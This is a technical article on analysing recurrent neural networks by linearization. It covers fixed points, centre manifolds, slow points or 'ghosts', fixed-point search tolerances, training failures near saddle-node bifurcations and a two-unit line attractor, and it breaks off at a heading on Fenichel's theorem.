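# Slow points, line attractors and the limits of linearization in recurrent networks

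## What linearization promises, and the three ways it fails

In a recurrent neural network, units feed their activity back to one another, so the network's state at each moment depends on its state the moment before. Neuroscientists build these networks as models of brain circuits, and engineers train them on tasks that unfold in time, such as reading a sentence word by word. Many of these networks, like many brain circuits, hold a memory in a pattern of activity that barely changes. An input pushes the activity into the pattern, which then stays fixed or drifts too slowly to do harm while the memory is in use.

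Training determines what outputs a network produces but not how it produces them, so researchers have to work out the mechanism afterwards. The usual method follows Sussillo and Barak's *Opening the Black Box* (2013). A computer searches for states where the network's activity stops changing or nearly does, and the researcher replaces the network's equations near each one with linear equations, which are far easier to understand. A theorem from around 1960 guarantees that this replacement is sound at certain states, but networks that hold memories in activity that barely changes tend to have their most interesting states close to where the guarantee fails.

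### A network as a dynamical system

The activity of a network with N units is a list of N numbers, and therefore a point in an N-dimensional space, the state space. In continuous time the velocity of that point depends on where it is:

dx/dt = F(x)

For the networks that Sussillo and Barak studied, the equation for unit i is, with a constant input,

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ) + bᵢ

The term −xᵢ makes an isolated unit's activity die away, Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i, and bᵢ is a constant input. The S-shaped function tanh turns each unit's activation into a firing rate between −1 and 1. Most networks in machine learning instead update in discrete steps, h(t+1) = F(h(t)), where h is the state and F gives the next state rather than the velocity.

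A fixed point is a state p that the dynamics leave exactly unchanged under a given constant input, so F(p) = 0 in continuous time and F(p) = p in discrete time. A network's fixed points can depend on the input. Sussillo and Barak trained one network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, each selected by a different constant input, and for each input they found a fixed point that did not exist without that input.

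Near a fixed point, write the state as p + δ, where δ is a small displacement. The Taylor expansion of the dynamics is

F(p + δ) = F(p) + Jδ + terms of second order and higher

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of first derivatives of F at p. In the network above, the entry in row i and column j is Wᵢⱼ times the slope of tanh at xⱼ, with 1 subtracted on the diagonal. That slope shrinks as a unit nears its maximum rate, so the Jacobian differs from state to state although the weights stay the same. Linearization keeps the constant and first-order terms and discards the rest. At a fixed point this leaves dδ/dt = Jδ, or δ(t+1) = Jδ(t) in discrete time.

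The eigenvectors of J separate this linear system into independent patterns. A right eigenvector is a pattern v with Jv = λv. Activity displaced along v grows or shrinks without changing shape, at a rate set by the eigenvalue λ. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and describe rotation. A left eigenvector w, for which wᵀJ = λwᵀ, measures how strongly a displacement excites the corresponding pattern. The two eigenvectors can point in quite different directions. In a network of two units with dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂, the right eigenvector for eigenvalue 0 is (1, 0), so the lasting activity is entirely in unit 1. The left eigenvector is (1, 1), so a pulse into unit 2 excites this pattern as much as an equal pulse into unit 1. If unit 1 starts at 0 and unit 2 at 1, unit 2 decays to 0 while unit 1 rises to 1 and stays there.

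The time constant of a pattern is the time activity along its eigenvector takes to fall to 1/e, or about 37 percent, of its starting value. In continuous time it equals −1 divided by the real part of λ. In discrete time each step multiplies the activity by λ, and the time constant is −1/ln|λ| steps. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives about 9.5 steps, 0.99 gives about 100 and 0.999 about 1,000. Estimates of long memories are therefore sensitive to small errors in the eigenvalue. An error of 0.005 either way in an eigenvalue of 0.99 puts the time constant anywhere from 66 to 200 steps. If the real part is zero in continuous time, or the modulus is one in discrete time, activity along the eigenvector neither grows nor decays in the linear system, and the direction is called neutral. A fixed point without neutral directions is hyperbolic.

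### The Hartman–Grobman theorem

David Grobman in 1959, and Hartman (1960), in *A lemma in the theory of structural stability of differential equations*, supplied the result that justifies working with the linear system at all. *A Note on Local Mode-in-State Participation Factors for Nonlinear Systems* (2018) gives it in full. Suppose that F has continuous first derivatives, that the fixed point lies at the origin, and that no eigenvalue of J has zero real part. Then there are open sets U and V, both containing the origin, and a map φ from U onto V, continuous and with a continuous inverse, such that

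φ(x(t)) = exp(Jt) φ(x(0))

for every starting state in U, over some interval of time around zero. The nonlinear paths near the fixed point are thus bent copies of the linear ones. They are not the same paths, as Venturi, in *Stability analysis of equilibria in nonlinear systems*, points out, but a continuous transformation carries each onto its counterpart. If the linear system is stable, so is the fixed point; if the linear system is a saddle, attracting in some directions and repelling in others, the fixed point is one too. A similar theorem covers discrete time. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, name it as the theoretical support for the whole practice of analysing trained networks through their fixed points.

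The theorem guarantees less than people who linearize networks often assume. It doesn't specify the size of U, which may be smaller than the ordinary noise in the network. It also doesn't preserve rates. The systems dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −100y count as equivalent because the map y = x¹⁰⁰ turns one into the other for positive values, even though their time constants differ a hundredfold. Stronger versions for smoother dynamics fix this by supplying a φ that is almost the identity close to the fixed point, so the eigenvalues give the true rates in the limit of small displacements. At a non-hyperbolic fixed point, the theorem gives no conclusion, as two one-line equations show.

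### Two cubics with one linearization

Consider

dx/dt = −x³ and dx/dt = +x³

Both have a fixed point at the origin, where their derivatives are also zero. They therefore have the same linearization, dx/dt = 0. Taken literally, this equation describes a perfect memory, because every state stays where it is forever.

Neither equation has a linear term. With x(0) = 1, the first has the solution x(t) = 1/√(1 + 2t), which falls to about 0.07 by t = 100. The second has the solution x(t) = 1/√(1 − 2t), which becomes infinite at t = 0.5. The origin attracts in the first equation and repels in the second because of the cubic term, which linearization discards.

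Even the stable equation, dx/dt = −x³, has no time constant. Its solution takes about 3.2/x₀² time units to fall to 37 percent of its starting value x₀, which is 3.2 units from 1, 320 from 0.1, and 32,000 from 0.01. The proportional rate of decay falls as x shrinks, so no exponential can match it. Similar dynamics arise in a single tanh unit that excites itself with weight exactly 1, which obeys dx/dt = −x + tanh(x). Since tanh(x) is x − x³/3 plus smaller terms near zero, the unit behaves there like dx/dt = −x³, but three times slower.

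The lecture chapter *Center manifolds* shows that, for one variable with lowest-order nonzero term axⁿ, the fixed point is asymptotically stable (nearby states remain nearby and converge to it) when a is negative and n is odd. Otherwise it is unstable.

Kvalheim and Sontag (2025), in *Global linearization of asymptotically stable systems without hyperbolicity*, prove that a continuous change of coordinates makes the dynamics linear around any asymptotically stable fixed point, hyperbolic or not. For dx/dt = −x³ with x positive, one such coordinate is y = exp(−1/(2x²)), which obeys dy/dt = −y. The theorem does little to help someone analyse slow memories in a network, because it applies only if the fixed point is stable, which is what the analyst needed to find out. The linear system can also be any stable one of the right dimension, so its eigenvalues carry no information about how long the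 network's memory lasts.

### The centre manifold

A network has many units, and typically only a few neutral directions among hundreds that decay. The centre manifold theorem separates the two groups. In the notation of the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Centre manifold*, let u stand for the coordinates along the neutral directions and v for all the others. Near the fixed point the system takes the form

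du/dt = Bu + g(u, v)

dv/dt = Cv + h(u, v)

where every eigenvalue of B has zero real part, no eigenvalue of C does, and the functions g and h contain only terms of second order and higher. The theorem guarantees a smooth curve or surface v = V(u), the centre manifold, which passes through the fixed point tangent to the neutral directions and which nearby trajectories starting on it do not leave while they stay close to the fixed point. There may be more than one such manifold, but they all lead to equivalent dynamics.

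By the reduction principle, the full system near the fixed point is then topologically equivalent, in the same sense as in the Hartman–Grobman theorem, to

du/dt = Bu + g(u, V(u))

dv/dt = Cv

The general form for systems with parameters is named after A. N. Shoshitaishvili, who published a first note on it, *Bifurcations of topological type at singular points of parametrized vector fields* (1972). The side directions become linear, while the neutral directions keep their nonlinear terms. If all the side directions decay, stability depends on those nonlinear terms. If the reduced equation is also stable, every nearby trajectory approaches some trajectory on the centre manifold exponentially fast, so after a short transient one equation in one variable may describe a network of a thousand units.

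Applying the principle takes some care, because the manifold is usually curved. *MATH 552 (2023W1) Lecture 25* (2023) has an example in which the curvature reverses the answer:

dx/dt = x³ − xy

dy/dt = −y + 2x²

At the origin the eigenvalues are 0, along x, and −1, along y. The fixed point is stable, but setting the decaying variable y to zero gives dx/dt = +x³, which makes it look unstable. The error arises because y settles onto a curve, approximately y = cx², rather than at zero. Along this curve dy/dt is of fourth order in x, so the second-order terms −cx² + 2x² must cancel, which gives c = 2. Substituting y = 2x² into the first equation then gives dx/dt = x³ − 2x³ = −x³, confirming stability. One can treat the decaying direction as linear only after finding this curve, which requires the nonlinear terms in the equation for y.

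### Line attractors, ring attractors and slow manifolds

*Center manifolds* contains a third possibility besides the two cubics. In the system

dx/dt = exp(2xy) − exp(x³)

dy/dt = exp(x²) − exp(2y)

both right-hand sides vanish at every point of the parabola y = x²/2. The eigenvalues at the origin are 0 and −2, and the reduced equation is exactly du/dt = 0. Here the linear picture of a neutral direction is right: states near the origin fall onto the parabola and stay where they land.

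Such an attracting continuum of fixed points is called a continuous attractor. If it forms a line, straight or curved, it is a line attractor, which can store a graded quantity such as a running total. A ring attractor closes on itself and is suited to storing an angle. In both cases F is zero all along the curve, so its derivative along the curve is also zero and every point is non-hyperbolic. The Hartman–Grobman theorem therefore does not apply at any point on a line attractor. But a zero eigenvalue at one fixed point does not establish that a line exists, since each of the cubics has one too.

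A slow manifold is an attracting invariant manifold, which is a smooth curve or surface in state space that draws in nearby trajectories and that trajectories starting on it do not leave. The state moves along it much more slowly than it approaches it from the side. A slow manifold may contain only a few isolated fixed points, or none. In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) argue that many networks said to have line or ring attractors are better described as having slow manifolds, because arbitrarily small changes to the dynamics can destroy a continuum of fixed points, whereas a slow manifold can survive them if it attracts strongly enough. Others keep the older name but qualify it. For example, *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) uses the term "approximate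 line attractor".

Over a short enough time, slow states are indistinguishable from fixed points. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two pulses it had received. Someone designing that network by hand might give it a plane of fixed points, with one dimension for each remembered pulse. The trained network instead had a two-dimensional sheet of slow states with only two fixed points. A trial lasted about 30 seconds, but they ran the network for 1,000 seconds to make the drift across the sheet visible.

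### Three failures that are easy to confuse

**A neutral eigenvalue leaves stability undecided.** In the example of the two cubics, the fixed point is a true one and the linear terms are correct, but they do not determine whether it is stable. This happens only at fixed points where at least one eigenvalue has a real part of zero and none has a positive real part, because a single eigenvalue with a positive real part makes the point unstable whatever the nonlinear terms are. The remedy is to compute the reduced equation on the centre manifold.

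Smith and colleagues say that non-hyperbolic fixed points could be a problem in theory but have not seemed to cause major trouble in practice. That is reasonable for exactly neutral points, since training would produce an eigenvalue of exactly 1 only by coincidence. But training for memory pushes eigenvalues towards 1. When Smith and colleagues trained networks to remember three binary inputs, jointly with a model that switches between linear approximations, the networks formed eight fixed points, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. The theorem may well hold this close to the boundary but cover only a tiny region.

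**A slow point may have no fixed point near it.** A slow point is a state s where the speed has a small local minimum that is not zero. The expansion there keeps its constant term:

dδ/dt = F(s) + Jδ

Sussillo and Barak hold that linearization remains useful at slow points if Jδ is larger than both the constant F(s) and the second-order term. The constant sets a minimum size for δ and the second-order term sets a maximum, so the useful region is something like a ring around s. They include the constant for correctness and report that it was negligible in practice. Marraffa and colleagues, however, state flatly that linear approximations are not valid around slow points.

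The disagreement is mostly about what "valid" means. Marraffa and colleagues are right that no theorem equates the behaviour near s with that of a linear system at rest, but the expansion can still approximate the velocity accurately over short times. Whether it is accurate enough depends on how long the memory must last. A constant drift of 0.001 per time unit moves the state by 0.03 in 30 time units and by 1 in 1,000. The drift matters most along the directions that memory researchers study, those with eigenvalues near zero, because Jδ almost vanishes there and F(s) may be the only term left.

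Current work often ignores the distinction between slow points and fixed points. *JEDI* (2026), which infers neural dynamics from recordings, describes fixed points as regions slow enough to permit a linear approximation. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) counts slow points among its fixed points and takes the largest eigenvalue modulus at each of the 100 slowest, which does not measure the drift there. The equation dx/dt = −x³ shows the risk. Its only fixed point is x = 0, but a search that accepted every state with a squared speed below 10⁻⁹ would return the whole interval from about −0.03 to 0.03 as approximate fixed points. Time constants computed from the Jacobian, −3x², would be about 370 time units at x = 0.03 and 3,300 at x = 0.01, although neither state is a fixed point. The interval could easily be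 mistaken for a short line attractor.

**The path may leave the region where the linear system holds.** This can happen even when the fixed point is a true one, it is hyperbolic, and the theorem applies. In the system dx/dt = −0.001x + x³, the origin is stable with a time constant of 1,000. From x = 0.05, the linear equation predicts a slow decay to about 0.018 by t = 1,000. But 0.05 lies beyond the unstable fixed points at about ±0.032, so the true solution grows and becomes infinite at about t = 255, an error that a better estimate of the eigenvalue would not fix.

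Marraffa and colleagues point out that a region of linearizable dynamics cannot contain two isolated fixed points or a periodic orbit, so a network that chooses between two stable states needs more than one linear system to describe it. Switching between linear systems introduces its own errors. When Smith and colleagues ran linearized dynamics forward over many steps from the fixed and slow points of an ordinarily trained network, the result drifted far from the real trajectory. They had to compare the two one step at a time, restarting from the true state each time.

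The accuracy of a linearization depends on how large the linear term is relative to the quadratic one, not on distance from the fixed point. In Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network, the oscillations ran far from the fixed points, yet the imaginary part of the unstable eigenvalues closely matched the target frequency in all 51 cases. This was because the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic one along every trajectory. Even there, the linear system accounts for only part of the behaviour. Its unstable eigenvalues describe a spiral that widens without limit, so the linearization gives the frequency of the network's sine wave but not its amplitude.

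## A slow point left behind when two fixed points vanish

A network left to run will often settle into a stable fixed point, and running its equations backward in time leads to fixed points that repel in every direction. Neither method finds saddles, which often control how a network moves from one stable state to another. Sussillo and Barak therefore search for low speed. They define

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

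which is half the squared speed, and let an optimizer adjust x until q stops falling, while the weights and the input stay constant. Because q is a sum of squares, it is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else. It usually has many minima, so they start the optimizer from many states, sampled from the network's activity during its task. They then compute the Jacobian wherever the optimizer stops.

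The method worked well on a network of 1,000 units that Sussillo and Barak trained to remember three bits. Each bit had its own input, which delivered pulses of +1 or −1 at random times. For each bit, the network had to remember the sign of the latest pulse on that input and ignore the other two inputs. The search found 26 fixed points from 600 starting states. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. The remaining two had four unstable directions each and no obvious function. To test whether the network used a saddle when it switched memories, Sussillo and Barak raised the strength of one input pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. The trajectories came closer to the saddle with each step until the pulse was strong enough to switch the network to the other memory.

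The optimizer can also stop at a slow point, where q is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak keep these states too, on the grounds that few tasks require a memory to last forever and that noise can make a very slow point indistinguishable from a fixed point. In symbols, their two conditions for linearizing at a slow point s are

|Jδ| > |F(s)|

|Jδ| > |second-order term in δ|

In Sussillo and Barak's pulse-averaging network, every slow point on the sheet of slow states had two eigenvalues close to zero and 98 belonging to patterns that decayed quickly. They concede that the sheet's two fixed points, where q was around 10⁻²¹, could also be slow points, though they see no practical difference.

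### The missing linear term

The two conditions run into trouble at exactly the states that the search returns. The gradient of q is JᵀF, the transposed Jacobian times the velocity, and at a minimum it must be zero. If the velocity F(s) is not zero, it must then be a left eigenvector of J with eigenvalue 0. Now let v be the unit vector in the direction of F(s). The component of velocity in that direction, at a small displacement δ from s, is

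vᵀF(s + δ) = |F(s)| + vᵀJδ + second-order terms

and the middle term is zero whichever way δ points. Linearization therefore predicts a constant speed along the flow. Any speeding up or slowing down comes from the terms that it discards.

A matrix with a left eigenvector for eigenvalue 0 also has a right one. For displacements δ of any size along the right eigenvector, Jδ is zero, so it cannot exceed |F(s)| and the first condition fails. The ring around s where linearization is supposed to hold therefore has a gap in this direction, and the state drifts out through it.

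Sussillo and Barak's own two-variable example shows this:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − x₁² − ¼ − a

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

When a is negative, the system has a stable fixed point and a saddle. As a rises to zero the two approach each other and merge, and for positive a neither exists. This is a saddle-node bifurcation, a bifurcation being a change in the number or stability of fixed points or other long-term behaviours. For positive a, q still has a minimum at (½, ½ + a/2), where both variables fall at the rate a/2. The Jacobian there has eigenvalue −2 along (1, −1) and 0 along (1, 1). (The paper prints the first as −√2.)

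The linear part correctly describes how sideways displacement decays, at rate 2, but it is zero along (1, 1). Once the sideways displacement has decayed, the average displacement u of the two variables from the slow point approximately obeys du/dt = −(a + u²)/2. The drift is slowest at u = 0 and twice as fast at u = ±√a. Sussillo and Barak correctly describe attraction along one axis and slow drift along the other, but their linear system leaves out the acceleration.

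Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, show that the same reduction works in any number of dimensions. They define a ghost as a slow point where every eigenvalue of J, apart from the zero eigenvalue that belongs to the flow, has a negative real part. Trajectories from all sides then funnel into a single channel. Let κ be the displacement along v. The rest of the displacement decays until it is proportional to κ, and what remains is one equation:

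dκ/dt = γ + βκ² + terms of third order and higher

Here γ is the speed |F(s)|, and β measures how the speed curves along the channel. Dinc and colleagues assume that β is not zero. It must in fact be positive, because otherwise the state would move more slowly a little further along the channel and s would not be a minimum of q. Substituting x = βκ and r = γβ, and dropping the higher terms, gives

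dx/dt = r + x²

This is the normal form of the saddle-node bifurcation, the simplest equation that shows the bifurcation. In the two-variable example, r is a/4. When r is negative, there are two fixed points, a stable one at −√(−r) and an unstable one at √(−r). When r is positive, there are none, and a state that starts far to the left passes through the bottleneck around zero and leaves on the right. The whole passage takes π/√r, or half that for a state that starts at zero.

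### How long the linear picture lasts

When r = 0.0001, the speed at the slow point x = 0 is 0.0001 and the Jacobian, 2x, is zero, so the model linearized there moves at a constant speed of 0.0001. The table compares the time the linearized model predicts for crossing an interval around zero with the time the full equation takes.

| Interval | Full equation | Linearized at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.001 to 0.001 | 19.9 | 20 |
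| −0.005 to 0.005 | 93 | 100 |
| −0.01 to 0.01 | 157 | 200 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 294 | 2,000 |
| −1 to 1 | 312 | 20,000 |

The linear model is very accurate within a tenth of √r, which is 0.01 here, but its estimate of the full crossing time is wrong by a factor of 64. The state spends half of the true crossing time between −√r and √r. This is why π/√r is a good estimate for a real network, where higher-order terms dominate once the state has left the bottleneck.

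Sussillo and Barak disagree with Marraffa and colleagues about linearizing at slow points, and these figures limit both positions. Near the slow point, the linear terms give good rates for the decay towards the channel. Along the channel, the linear model works for distances well below √(γ/β) and times well below 1/√(γβ), where 1/√(γβ) is about a third of the crossing time. With r = 0.0001 and a start at the centre, the predicted displacement is 8 percent too small after 50 time units and 36 percent too small after 100. After 150, the true displacement is more than nine times the predicted one. Linearizing at a slow point can therefore show how a network responds in the first moments after a pulse, but not how long the memory lasts, because that depends on the second-order term.

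Switching among many linear models can approximate a network better than using one. Sussillo and Barak replaced their averaging network with 2,000 linear systems, one for each of 2,000 slow points, and kept the constant term in each. At every time step they used the system belonging to the nearest slow point. After a new pulse, the network has to store the pulse as its latest value and move the previous value into second place. Over simulations of 20 seconds, the linear systems reproduced the first operation fairly well, with a mean squared error of 0.0067, and the second much less well, with a mean squared error of 0.074. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27, for pulses between −1 and 1.

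Marraffa and colleagues replace the patchwork of linear models with a single nonlinear model, fitted on a spectral submanifold, which is a smooth low-dimensional surface attached to a true fixed point. The method therefore cannot start from a ghost, because the fixed points there have vanished.

### Fixed points that do not exist

The more serious risk is that a researcher mistakes a slow point for a fixed point. If r is still 0.0001 and the search stops as soon as q falls to 2 × 10⁻⁸, a search that starts on the left stops at x = −0.01. The Jacobian there is −0.02, so the state looks like a stable fixed point with a time constant of 50. A search that starts on the right stops at x = +0.01, where the Jacobian is +0.02 and the state looks like an unstable fixed point.

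If r were −0.0001 instead, the equation would have true fixed points at exactly those two places, with the same eigenvalues. A loose search cannot distinguish the two systems, even though the one with true fixed points holds a memory indefinitely and the other loses it after about 300 time units.

At x = −0.01 the velocity is 0.0002. Even with this constant term included, the linear model wrongly predicts that the state will approach x = 0 and stop. If the optimizer instead runs all the way to its minimum, it ends at x = 0, where q is 5 × 10⁻⁹ and the Jacobian is zero. If this state falls within the tolerance, it looks like a point on a line attractor, with an infinite time constant.

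The normal form also shows how strict a tolerance has to be. At the slowest state q is γ²/2, so the crossing time is

π/√(β√(2q))

With β = 1, a trajectory takes at least 84 time units to cross a ghost that meets a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, and at least 840 for a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰, so making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter lengthens the shortest crossing only tenfold. If Sussillo and Barak's two doubtful fixed points were ghosts with β = 1, crossing either would take about 470,000 time units, which supports their view that the distinction between ghosts and true fixed points makes no practical difference in that network.

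Researchers still choose tolerances in very different ways, and Marraffa and colleagues object that the choice is subjective. *JEDI* uses 10⁻¹⁵ for a network trained on a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for networks fitted to recordings from monkey motor cortex. The looser tolerance is reasonable for those recordings, which last 150 time steps. A state that just meets it would move by less than 0.01 in that time, and a ghost with β = 1 would take around 500 steps to cross. But 10⁻⁹ is not strict enough to show that the activity would stay at the supposed attractors indefinitely.

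In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms and sustain each for 4,500 steps. They searched for fixed points from six starting states for each rhythm and accepted a point when q fell below 10⁻¹⁰. A slow point that meets this tolerance takes at least 840 steps to cross if β is 1, but at least 5,900 if β is 0.02. The true β may be closer to 0.02, since the units began training with time constants of 50 steps, but it would have to be calculated to be sure.

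*Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* trained a separate network for each of 92 people, with and without schizophrenia, and constrained its connections to resemble a pattern derived from that person's brain scans. The study kept the slowest 100 of about 1,000 candidate states rather than setting a tolerance in advance. The resulting cutoffs averaged about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the first memory period and 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ for the second. A state at the first cutoff moves by about 0.0018 per step, or 0.18 in 100 steps if its speed stays the same.

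The study found smaller leading eigenvalues in networks built from brains with a sharper division between sensory and association areas (correlations of −0.42 and −0.38 in the two memory periods). It concludes that these networks hold memories more stably. But the cutoffs were also lower in those networks, so the comparison mixes differences in stability with differences in how close the sampled states were to rest. Using the same cutoff for all networks, then running longer simulations, would help separate the two.

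Some networks can be tested for fixed points without a tolerance. If each unit's response consists of straight segments, the state space divides into regions in which the dynamics are exactly linear. *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) solves for the one candidate fixed point of each region and checks whether it lies inside that region. If it lies outside, the region contains no fixed point, however slowly the state moves there. The method requires that the region's linear map have no eigenvalue of exactly 1. The test would apply to the networks in the schizophrenia study, whose units output either zero or their input, but it does not apply to tanh networks, where the curvature is spread over the whole state space.

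For those networks, the easiest check is to tighten the tolerance. With r = 0.0001 no state has q below 5 × 10⁻⁹, so a search with a cutoff of 10⁻⁹ correctly returns nothing. But a stricter search can also discard the states that carry the memory. Xu and Barak (2020), in *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractors*, ran into this problem in networks that keep track of an agent's position in a square arena. They let the activity relax from recorded states and tested how well they could still decode position. After about 25 steps the accuracy began to fall, because the states were collapsing onto fixed points unrelated to position. They decided when to stop by how accurately they could decode position, which the network has to remember, rather than by speed.

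Another check is to run the full network from each candidate state, as Sussillo and Barak did with the averaging network. The run must last longer than the memory being studied. From x = −0.01 in the example, the state reaches −0.003 after 50 time units and +0.002 after 100. A researcher who stopped there, after two of the apparent time constants, would wrongly conclude that the state was converging to a fixed point near zero. In a longer run, it reaches 0.027 after 200 time units and 1 after about 235.

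Computing the second-order term takes more work but gives the most information. Once the optimizer has converged on a slow point, γ is the remaining speed, and β follows from the second derivative of F along the right eigenvector for eigenvalue 0. Together they give a predicted crossing time that a simulation can test. The formula applies only when there is a single slow direction and all others decay. The averaging network's sheet has two slow directions, so one equation in one variable is not enough.

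### What ghosts do to training

A network can learn to produce a delay by forming a ghost and adjusting its speed. Dinc and colleagues analyse the smallest possible case, in which dx/dt = r + x² is the entire network and r is the only thing that training can change. The state starts at zero, and the output switches from 0 to 1 when x passes a high threshold. The task is to output 0 until time T and 1 from then until 2T. With a very high threshold the switch comes at π/(2√r), so the correct value is r* = π²/(4T²). The total squared error is

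L(r) = |T − π/(2√r)| for r above r*/4, and L(r) = T below it

Gradient descent changes r in proportion to the slope of L. The slope at ten times r* is 32 times smaller than just above r*, so training is slow at first and then speeds up. In a simulation with T = 100 that started at ten times r*, the error fell abruptly at around the 1,500th update. No fixed point appeared or vanished, because r stayed positive, so a sudden improvement during training is not by itself evidence of a bifurcation.

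Below r*/4 the switch would come only after the trial has ended. The output is 0 throughout, a small change in r makes no difference to it, and the slope is exactly zero. Dinc and colleagues call this the no-learning zone. Training can easily fall into it, because the slope does not fade as r approaches the correct value. Its size there is 2T³/π², and the edge of the zone is only ¾r* away. An update that covers this distance in one step requires a learning rate, the factor that multiplies the slope, of

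α* = 3π⁴/(32T⁵)

For T = 100 the critical rate is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, and in their simulations learning failed at that rate and above. Doubling the delay lowers the critical rate by a factor of 32. If the error is averaged over time rather than summed, the critical rate falls as T⁻⁴, so doubling the delay lowers it by a factor of 16.

Dinc and colleagues trained networks of 100 tanh units to see how much of this carries over to larger networks. They began with connection matrices of rank one, which let units influence one another only through a single shared pattern. At a moderate learning rate, such a network formed a ghost as its error suddenly dropped. It had exactly one fixed point throughout, away from the ghost. At a higher learning rate, the network underwent a saddle-node bifurcation and got stuck with a gradient near zero.

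Networks with unrestricted connections also formed ghosts on two standard memory tasks, alongside fixed points and curved trajectories that served the same purpose. They too had a critical learning rate, but the exact power law is less certain for them. A larger network can change β as well as γ, and Dinc and colleagues do not expect it to follow the formula. Their experiments on larger networks varied the learning rate but not the delay, so they show that a critical rate exists but not how fast it falls with delay.

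The no-learning zone differs from vanishing gradients, which arise when units sit near their maximum or minimum rates and barely respond to changes. In a stuck network that Dinc and colleagues examined, most units were well inside their responsive range, but the network's wrong output was so far from its threshold that small weight changes could not alter it.

Two remedies have been proposed. One is to let training adjust more independent patterns of connections, even if the task needs only one. On the delay task, the critical learning rate of unrestricted networks was nearly 100 times that of rank-one networks, although some unrestricted networks still got stuck. The other is to make the output less confident by having it change gradually between 0 and 1 instead of switching sharply, so that the slope is still large enough to learn from when the answer is wrong. Of 100 rank-one networks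 trained at a high rate, 48 were in the no-learning zone after 6,000 passes through the task, and lowering their output confidence allowed them to learn it again. In unrestricted networks, lowering the confidence raised accuracy on a task with two cues, in some cases to a perfect score, but when it was too low the networks could not sustain their learning.

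## A two-unit line attractor and what survives when it is perturbed

A ghost delays activity for a while and then lets it go. To hold a graded value, a network needs many neighbouring states at which activity can stop, and two units are enough to provide them. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, study a pair of units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − wx₂]₊

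dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − wx₁]₊

The brackets [ ]₊ set negative values to zero, so a unit receives no drive when its total input is negative. Each unit has a constant input of 1. Ságodi and colleagues set w, the strength of the inhibition, to 1.

With w = 1 and both units above threshold, setting either equation to zero gives the same condition, x₁ + x₂ = 1. Every point on the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0) is therefore a fixed point. The dynamics near the segment are easiest to follow through the sum of the two activities, s, and their difference, d = x₁ − x₂:

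ds/dt = 2 − (1 + w)s

dd/dt = −(1 − w)d

The eigenvalues are −(1 + w) for the sum and −(1 − w) for the difference. When w = 1, they are −2 and 0, so the sum quickly returns to 1 while the difference stays constant and serves as the memory. If a disturbance moves the state to (0.8, 0.4), the state settles at (0.7, 0.3), where the difference is still 0.4.

Mutual inhibition acts here as positive feedback. When unit 1 is more active, it suppresses unit 2, which then suppresses unit 1 less. At w = 1 this feedback exactly offsets the decay of the difference in their activity. The network can therefore add up its inputs over time. If unit 1 receives more input than unit 2, the difference in activity grows at a rate equal to the excess. This also makes the network sensitive to bias. A permanent mismatch of 0.01 between the two inputs moves the state from one end of the segment to the other in 200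 time units.

### Changing the inhibition by one percent

| w | Eigenvalues between the thresholds | Fixed points | Where the state ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −1.99 and −0.01 | One, stable, at (0.5025, 0.5025) | The middle |
| 1 | −2 and 0 | The whole segment | Where it was put |
| 1.01 | −2.01 and +0.01 | A saddle at (0.4975, 0.4975) and stable states at (1, 0) and (0, 1) | The end nearer to the start |

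At w = 0.99 the feedback is too weak and the difference decays, while at w = 1.01 it is too strong and the difference grows until one unit's activity reaches zero. In the state (1, 0), unit 2 has a total input of 1 − 1.01 = −0.01, which keeps it off. A system is structurally unstable if arbitrarily small changes to its equations can alter its pattern of fixed points and trajectories in this way.

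The equation for d also shows how accurate the inhibition must be. If each unit has a time constant τ rather than 1, then τ dd/dt = −(1 − w)d, and the time constant of the memory is

T = τ/|1 − w|

When w is above 1, the difference grows by a factor of about 2.7 in this time. Units with a time constant of 0.1 seconds can hold a memory for 10 seconds if w is within 1 percent of its ideal value, and for 100 seconds if it is within 0.1 percent. *How the brain keeps the eyes still* (1996), an early and influential proposal of this kind, relies on learning to tune the positive feedback precisely.

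Tuning the eigenvalue alone is not enough to produce a line attractor. If the two inhibitory weights differ, the slow eigenvalue is −1 plus the square root of their product. With a weight of 1.01 onto unit 1 and 1/1.01 onto unit 2, this eigenvalue is still exactly zero, but there are no longer any fixed points between the thresholds. Instead, the state drifts at constant speed towards (0, 1), taking about 200 time units in all. A researcher who looked only at the Jacobian would see no difference from a perfect line attractor.

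Ságodi and colleagues also randomly change all four weights, including each unit's connection to itself. They find a single stable fixed point in three quarters of cases and two stable states separated by a saddle in the rest. A stable state exists at (or very near) an end of the segment if the change in the active unit's self-connection is greater than the change in its connection to the other unit, counting weaker inhibition as a positive change. (These inequalities are printed the wrong way round in the paper, but its numerical examples of the two cases are correct.) If the changes are small, independent and drawn from the same distribution, each end has an even chance of being stable. Both ends are therefore stable a quarter of the time, only one end half the time, and neither a quarter of the time, in which case the only fixed point lies between them. The line survives only if the two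 changes are exactly equal for each unit, which has probability zero.

### What Fenichel's theorem guarantees

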